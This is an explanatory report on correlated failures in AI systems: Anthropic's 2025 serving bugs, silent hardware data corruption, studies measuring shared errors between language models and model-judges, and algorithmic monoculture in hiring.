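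The same separation made the faults harder to notice. If TPUs handle a third of all requests and a fault spoils 3% of their answers, only 1% of all answers are bad. Fewer people are affected, so fewer complain, and those who do may hear from others that Claude is working normally. Anthropic writes that each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) was also incomplete at first. On 9 September it described two faults, evidently the routing and compiler ones, but left out the corrupted output that the company had fixed a week earlier.

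Using TPUs also exposed Claude to a bug in the TPU compiler. GPU and Trainium software have their own bugs, so a developer that uses all three chips is exposed to more bugs, but each bug affects fewer requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that outside engineers pointed out how hard it is to serve one model on three platforms.

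Comparing hardware did help with the diagnosis. Once engineers had reduced the compiler error to a short program, it gave correct answers on ordinary CPUs and wrong ones on TPUs, which showed that the program's logic was sound. But this comparison needed only a CPU, and Anthropic already knew where to look. Anthropic says users' complaints prompted the investigation, not a comparison between chips.

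### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. For example, if a bad token leads Claude to write "a city called Paris" instead of "Paris", a benchmark that marks only the final answer will still give full credit.

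Benchmark scores also vary by chance. On 1,000 randomly drawn questions, a model that gets 80% right on average will typically score about 1.3 points above or below that. A fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the average by only 0.64 points. A benchmark sent straight to the correct server also can't detect real requests going to the wrong one. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and that it has developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

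Privacy rules slowed the investigation too, because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported. The compiler error was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

### Chips that return wrong results without warning

A compiler bug can affect every chip that runs the same program. Individual chips can also be defective, and some defects cause silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error.

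Google's engineers estimate that about 1,000 of every million Google processors silently corrupt data at some point, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*). Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. Google inserted checks into thousands of training jobs and found that a typical defective AI chip produced a wrong output about once every 1,100 hours, or 45 days.

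Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip but not in a large training run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites similar figures from other large operators: Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. The true rates must be somewhat higher, because operators can count only the corruption they notice.

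Testing chips before use catches only some defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular operations and numbers. The built-in error correction for memory didn't help, because the errors arose in the arithmetic.

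To measure the effect on training, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that fixed the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the defect. The defects altered the gradient, which determines how a model's parameters change at each training step, by at most about 5% of its size. In longer runs, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, stayed close to normal, but the parameters drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. Most existing models fine-tuned on the faulty machines came out about as good as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, but on some machines the loss jumped suddenly, and a few models were ruined.

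The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues, while other errors bias later steps and do lasting damage. Errors that an operator catches in time can be remedied with fairly little extra computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

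Meta points out that a defective chip serving a finished model can produce wrong answers for thousands of people. Each person sees only their own answer, and operators have no training loss to monitor.

### Repeating a calculation on another chip

A defect usually affects only one chip, so repeating a calculation on another chip can reveal it. If both chips are the same model and run the same instructions in the same order, they return the same bits when healthy, and any difference points to a fault. A mismatch between two chips doesn't show which one is wrong, but comparing more chips can. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Meta repeats a calculation across the GPUs in a server and removes the server from use if one GPU's result differs from all the rest.

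Operators can check for faults without repeating every calculation. The system that Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance runs quick checks during training and fully repeats only suspicious calculations, when a GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86%.

Checking a chip's output against an identical chip doesn't reveal an error they share. If a compiler makes every TPU drop the most probable token, a second TPU may well drop it too and give the same wrong answer. A GPU runs different instructions from a different compiler, so it probably won't make the same error. But its output also won't match the TPU's bit for bit, even when both chips are working properly.

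The reason is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips divide long sums differently among their processing units, so they add in different orders. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't guarantee that one of its main AI software libraries will give bit-for-bit identical results across its own chip architectures.

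These differences are tiny, but they can change a model's text. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three generations of Nvidia GPU, with each model always choosing its most probable token. The text differed between chips on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the benchmark. Near-ties were common enough to explain this. At about one position in a hundred, the most probable token was at most 10% more likely than the second.

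A model can answer the same prompt differently even on one kind of chip. According to a Thinking Machines Lab paper quoted by Willison (2025), this happens mainly because the number of requests processed together changes with demand, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. An operator that raised an alarm whenever two answers differed would therefore get mostly false alarms.

One solution is to fix the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic and got identical results from those layers on all three GPUs. Whole answers then differed on at most 0.08% of problems. They say that doing the same across chips from different companies remains an open problem. But *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance's engineers already use exact comparisons to check changes that involve different kinds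 of chip, though this takes careful control over the software.

The usual alternative is to accept small differences, but any tolerance loose enough to allow for rounding will also let some faults through. Zhang and colleagues trained tens of models on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips and found that the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. A defect that shifted the loss by 0.1% would fall within that margin. Real defects can be that subtle. One GPU that Zheng and colleagues studied changed results by less than 0.001.

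### When a second platform is worth having

Another chip of the same model is usually the better check for silent data corruption, because the operator can compare results exactly. A different platform is better at detecting faults shared by every chip of one kind, if their effects are much larger than rounding differences. The effects of the Claude compiler error were large enough. In the example about France, ordinary rounding might lead a GPU to put "Paris" at 90.0% and a TPU to put it at 89.9%, but if "Paris" is missing from the TPU's list, there is a fault.

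Such a check should compare the lists of likely tokens rather than finished answers, which often differ harmlessly. It should also use real requests, because the compiler error appeared only with certain batch sizes. If the error affected one TPU answer in 1,000 and Anthropic rechecked 1% of a million answers on GPUs, it would recheck about ten faulty ones. That might reveal the problem within hours instead of weeks, and would add about 1% to the computing for those requests. A customer could make a rougher comparison by sending the same questions to Claude through Anthropic's API and through Bedrock. In late August 2025, stray Thai characters in answers from only one of them would have been a strong clue.

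When a fault is obvious, a second platform helps only with recovery. Once engineers know that TPU servers are inserting Thai into English answers, they can move requests to GPUs until they find the cause. Anthropic instead reversed the faulty changes, which is simpler when engineers know which change to reverse. Moving requests also requires spare capacity. If three platforms each handle a third of the requests and one fails, the other two must each take on 50% more. Each platform must therefore normally keep a third of its capacity idle, which is expensive when computing is scarce. A second platform would not have fixed the routing fault, because requests can go to the wrong server whatever chip it uses.

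Keeping both platforms working well takes more effort. Zhang and colleagues describe how Meta trained its recommendation models on both AMD's and Nvidia's chips. Engineers rewrote or retuned much of the software, sometimes changed the models themselves, and built monitoring tools to match those they had for Nvidia. Across ten models, AMD's chips then averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's, though individual models ranged from 82% to 130%. Some of the authors work for AMD, which has an interest in that result. AI agents did part of the rewriting, so adding a platform is probably getting easier.

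Reliability took longer. AMD's chips brought new kinds of failure, including silent corruption. Their rate of failed training jobs had more than halved from its peak by October 2026, but was still approaching Nvidia's. Meta's own test for silent corruption caught more than twice as many cases as AMD's diagnostic tool, so a smaller company that relied on AMD's tool would have missed over half of them.

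## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

A customer can catch mistakes by comparing the answers of two developers' models, unless both give the same wrong answer. Researchers have given many models the same tests to measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions, and how often their wrong answers then match. They agree that the overlap is large, but not on how much of it comes from similarities between the models.

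### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the models always fail on the same questions. Both are wrong with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When *r* is 1, the two terms add up to *p*, so the second model is wrong whenever the first is.

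If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions (0.01 + 0.045), compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A user who compares their answers still gets a warning when the two wrong answers differ. If the wrong answers match 60% of the time, both models give the same wrong answer on 3.3% of questions. Independent errors spread evenly over three wrong options would match only a third of the time, so just 0.33% of questions would have an undetected error. Correlation makes undetected errors ten times as common in this example, but comparing answers still exposes about two-thirds of the first model's mistakes.

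*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that two models with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong on a share p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) of questions, where r is the correlation between their errors. That share can't exceed the better model's error rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent and on 5% at worst, which is ten times as many for the same accuracies.

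### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before language models, software engineers faced this problem in "N-version programming", where several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

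Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

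Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures. The difference is roughly 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

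About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer keeps only a few digits. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. The most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes.

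Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle, and that people are now experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they are likely to have even more in common than the students' programs did.

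### Shared wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often language models make the same mistakes. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

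| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected from random wrong choices | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

These figures leave out questions that only one model got wrong, so they don't measure how many errors a comparison would catch. Another of Kim and colleagues' measures comes closer because it includes every question that at least one model in a pair got wrong. On both leaderboards, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of these questions. The models would have disagreed on the other 76%, so a person checking the disagreements would have found an error each time. The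 example with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 gives almost the same result, 23%.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. A customer who buys the best models from two developers may therefore get less of a second opinion on the questions both get wrong, although there will be fewer such questions.

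Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Someone who paid both companies for a second opinion would have learned almost nothing from comparing their answers, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

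### Models that mark other models

Shared mistakes also distort the results when developers and customers use one model to grade another, as they often do because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge and treated its own answers as correct. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

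Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 100 questions and grades a model that is right on 70. Both are wrong on 11 questions, and they give the same answer on about seven of those, so the judge marks seven wrong answers as correct. On four other questions the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the judge marks four right answers as wrong. The model therefore scores 73 instead of 70. A better model that is right on 92 questions might gain three marks and lose ten, for a score of 85. A company that uses its current supplier's model to test a new one could therefore reject a better product.

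Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that had to decide whether a written answer was right. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

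CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models, with the same accuracies as the pair being compared, would give the same answer if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% and share a wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 is the maximum. When a model's probabilities are available, CAPA uses them instead of only the top choice, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

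Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models on questions from a hard benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arises because good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

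Goel and colleagues also tested "weak-to-strong" training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, much as people might one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it improved most where the two had differed most beforehand. Much of that pattern came from differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation between similarity and improvement from −0.85 to −0.35.

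Finally, they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result. If this continues, people will come to rely more on models to check other models just as those checks become less independent.

### Three developers' forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models on real-world predictions rather than exam questions. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

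The models might have known some of the outcomes from their training data, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, about the same as before. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Spiro concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise", and compares their correlations with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

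That comparison is shaky because the human range comes from other research, and this way of measuring error produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. If two people always say 50%, both will be off by 50 percentage points in the same direction on every question, so their errors will have a correlation of 1. If half the questions resolve to yes and two forecasters independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86, because both are measured against the same outcomes. A fair test would be to compute the same figure for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

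The models' common tendency to say "yes" is better evidence of a shared weakness. So far, this tendency doesn't seem to have spread to people on Metaculus. Spiro looked at 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched, and found no clear sign that the crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts beyond its normal movement towards the truth. But the sample was so small that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

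### Similar models or just hard questions

The same problem affects the exam results. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that both models always get right and 20 hard ones that each model has a 50% chance of getting wrong. Each model gets 10% of the test wrong on average. If their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on about five of the 20 (20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5% of the test. Across the whole test, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, which arises only because some questions are harder than others.

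Hard questions can also explain why models choose the same wrong answer. If 80% of the models that err choose one tempting wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two independent models that both err will choose the same option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). That is more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on data from the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) A monoculture means that many users depend on the same system, or on systems that behave alike. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. The baselines used by Kim's and Goel's groups accounted for accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Jo and colleagues added difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational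 testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also accounted for tempting wrong options. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

However, this baseline can also hide real similarity. The method treats a question as hard if many of the models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false fact, they would all fail on questions about it, and the method would attribute those failures to the questions' difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. The models looked almost unrelated, though they probably share much of their design and training. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models,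 which got some of the "hard" questions right. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't establish whether there is a monoculture, because the Helm models may be too alike to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and they fell into two clusters that roughly followed developer and model family rather than a split between, say, mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

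The evidence that models with a shared developer or architecture make more similar mistakes is also fairly strong. All pairs on a leaderboard answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't easily explain why pairs from one company agree more than others. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is less certain, because errors in the answer key could contribute to it. If 5% of a test's official answers were wrong, two perfect models would both be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their answers would always match. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation.

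*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, so Kohli could measure difficulty by how much they disagreed instead of estimating it from the models themselves. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). For these nine models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

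The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies should have reached about 94%. Human disagreement explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer division by difficulty. Across three datasets of this kind, at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained. This is the best evidence that the models share errors for reasons other than question difficulty, though human disagreement may not identify the questions that are hard for models. About half of the cases in which all nine were wrong involved choosing "contradiction" too readily. Because the correct answer is defined as the one most people gave, the models may simply share a stricter standard for contradiction than people use.

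The baseline doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch mistakes. In the example with 20 hard questions, both models are wrong on 5% of the test whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson made the same point about people who have to rely on programs that fail together. But the reason does matter when choosing a remedy. If models fail together because they learned from the same material, a developer that trains differently could offer a better check. If the questions are just hard, a market with twenty developers would leave the same errors undetected as one with three, until someone built a more accurate model.

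### What another developer's model adds

In one experiment, pairing models from different families did little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models from five families whether given claims were true, and also read the answers from the models' internal activity using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

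Under the joint-error formula, if two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each model is wrong only 10% of the time, both are wrong 4.2% of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and 5.5% of the time even if the correlation rises to 0.5. A customer choosing a second model should therefore usually consider its accuracy before who developed it.

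Other work from 2026 found similarly weak family effects:

- Chen measured average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set (Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*).
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect when small models made rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from 30 models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.
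- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers also replaced the single judge with various teams of models. The team whose errors were least like the judge's improved the result by 10 points, while the team whose errors were most like the judge's improved it by 3. The researchers tested only six such arrangements, but the results suggest that a customer should measure how differently two models err on the customer's own kind of question instead of relying on the makers' names. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards could publish this measurement for every pair of models, since they already have all the models' answers.

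Diversity can also make results worse if it means adding weaker models. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the mixed questions and 10 points less accurate on the hard ones. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one that was right. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, answers from three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

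With more than two models, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to predict how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. All three might fail on the first question, and each might fail alone on one of the others. Or they might all get the first question right, with a different pair failing on each of the rest. Every pair fails together on exactly one question in both cases, but all three fail together only in the first.

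Chen therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. Sixty-seven models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Some of these failures could be grading errors, because an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer in an unusual form will reject it from every model.

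The models were much more likely to all fail on the same question when they had to write their own answers. At least one model chose the right answer to each multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, there were ten that no model got right. Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models each have a one-in-four chance of guessing right, the chance that all of them miss is about three in ten million. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, while most customers ask for written answers, so the published figures may understate how often models fail together in practice. But written answers can be wrong in many different ways, and a customer who sees models disagree will know that at least one is wrong.

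When two models agree on something false, it is sometimes possible to detect the error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check gave lower bounds of 2% to 11%. It can't detect the more dangerous case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

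### Why models err alike

The most obvious cause is shared data. All the large developers train on much of the public internet, so a mistake that is common there can end up in every model. Spiro offers weak evidence for this. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters on Metaculus already overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of question as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87, which would make sense if the models had learned these habits from human writing. But that figure rests on only five categories, and the resemblance disappeared among questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch.

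Developers also tune their models in similar ways after the initial training, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards more similar errors was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Architecture may matter less than the data or the tuning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, but in a preliminary comparison in the same analysis, Mamba, a different design, didn't appear to make errors much more diverse.

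A third possible cause is that some developers train on the outputs of other developers' models. This is cheap, and the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its knowledge. Such training would explain why two companies' products sometimes fail in nearly the same way, but developers rarely disclose it, and none of these experiments isolates its effect. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep this kind of training from distorting their results, but that doesn't work if one developer has trained on another's outputs. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products protects the company from competition, but such terms may also help keep rival models different.

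Errors in the tests explain part of the overlap in models' mistakes, but probably not most of it. In the study of numerical estimates, researchers flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

Researchers are also looking for ways to predict which pairs of models will make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared wrong answers to how differently two models produce text. It compares how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. This partly addresses the objection that models may choose the same wrong answer because it is a tempting option. A customer that has no test questions with known answers could use such a measure to choose a second model.

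### Training models to fail on different cases

A developer could try to make several models that fail on different cases, rather than rely on separate developers' models to differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce several models that are each accurate but seldom all fail on the same case. Their work is mathematical and concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loans, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

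Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on why they fail. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Suppose a developer trains three models on the same data with fresh random choices, and each training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that wrongly rejects a certain applicant. If the failure comes only from the random choices, the chance that all three models reject the applicant is 0.1% (0.1³). If it comes from the data, all three will probably make the same mistake, and the chance stays near 10%.

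Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining works for "replicable" learning methods, which usually produce the same model from two different samples of data if the random choices are the same. The model therefore depends much more on the random choices than on the particular sample, so changing those choices can produce models that fail in different places.

Another option is to train each model on separate data. In the example, three models trained on independent datasets also have a 0.1% chance of all failing, whatever the cause, but the developer needs three times as much data to give each model as much as before. Cohen and colleagues show that some increase in data is unavoidable in the worst case.

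One explanation for shared mistakes is that a small group of people is missing from the training data. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with unusual backgrounds, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, however many times the developer retrains. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. A lender that knew the group existed could also deliberately collect examples from it. Competing lenders that gathered their own data might miss different groups, but if they all bought the same dataset, they would miss the same people.

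## Hiring when employers share a model

Job applicants don't choose the software that screens them. If several employers use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes, they may all reject an applicant whom the software undervalues. This can also hurt the employers, who all miss the same good candidates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Many buy them from the same few vendors. In May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

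### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can end up with weaker staff because they all adopt the same, more accurate ranking. In the paper's model, two employers each want to hire one person from the same pool. They value the same qualities but can't observe an applicant's true value, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. Each employer can use either its own recruiter's ranking, which is independent of the other employer's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking.

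Both employers know how accurate the two methods are when they choose between them. One employer is then picked at random to hire first. That employer takes the top applicant on its list, and the other takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its own list. Applicants accept whatever offer they get.

Suppose there are three applicants, Ana, Ben and Cara, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of a ranking is

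φ^(−d) / Z

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy of the method, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A recruiter with an accuracy of 2 produces the correct order 38% of the time and the exact reverse 5% of the time. If the algorithm's accuracy is 2.15, it puts Ana first 59% of the time, compared with 57% for a recruiter. An employer can then expect a hire of the following value:

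| | If the other employer uses its recruiter | If the other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Using its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Using the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then expects 1.233, less than the 1.241 it would expect if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.466 but lowers that of the second hire from 1.054 to 1.000. If two recruiters put different people first, the second employer gets its own first choice, who is better on average than its second choice. With a shared list, the second employer always has to take the second name. For example, if the algorithm ranks Cara first, Ben second and Ana third, the employers hire Cara and Ben. A separate recruiter who had to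 choose between Ben and Ana would pick Ana two times out of three.

The loss in this example is only 0.7%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, one employer does better by keeping its recruiter. Above it, the algorithm is so accurate that both employers gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this ranking model, such a range exists however accurate the recruiters are. In another example with a different kind of ranking error, the loss is about 4%. They also found exceptions. Independence has no value under one standard ranking model, and in a case with 15 applicants an employer did better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

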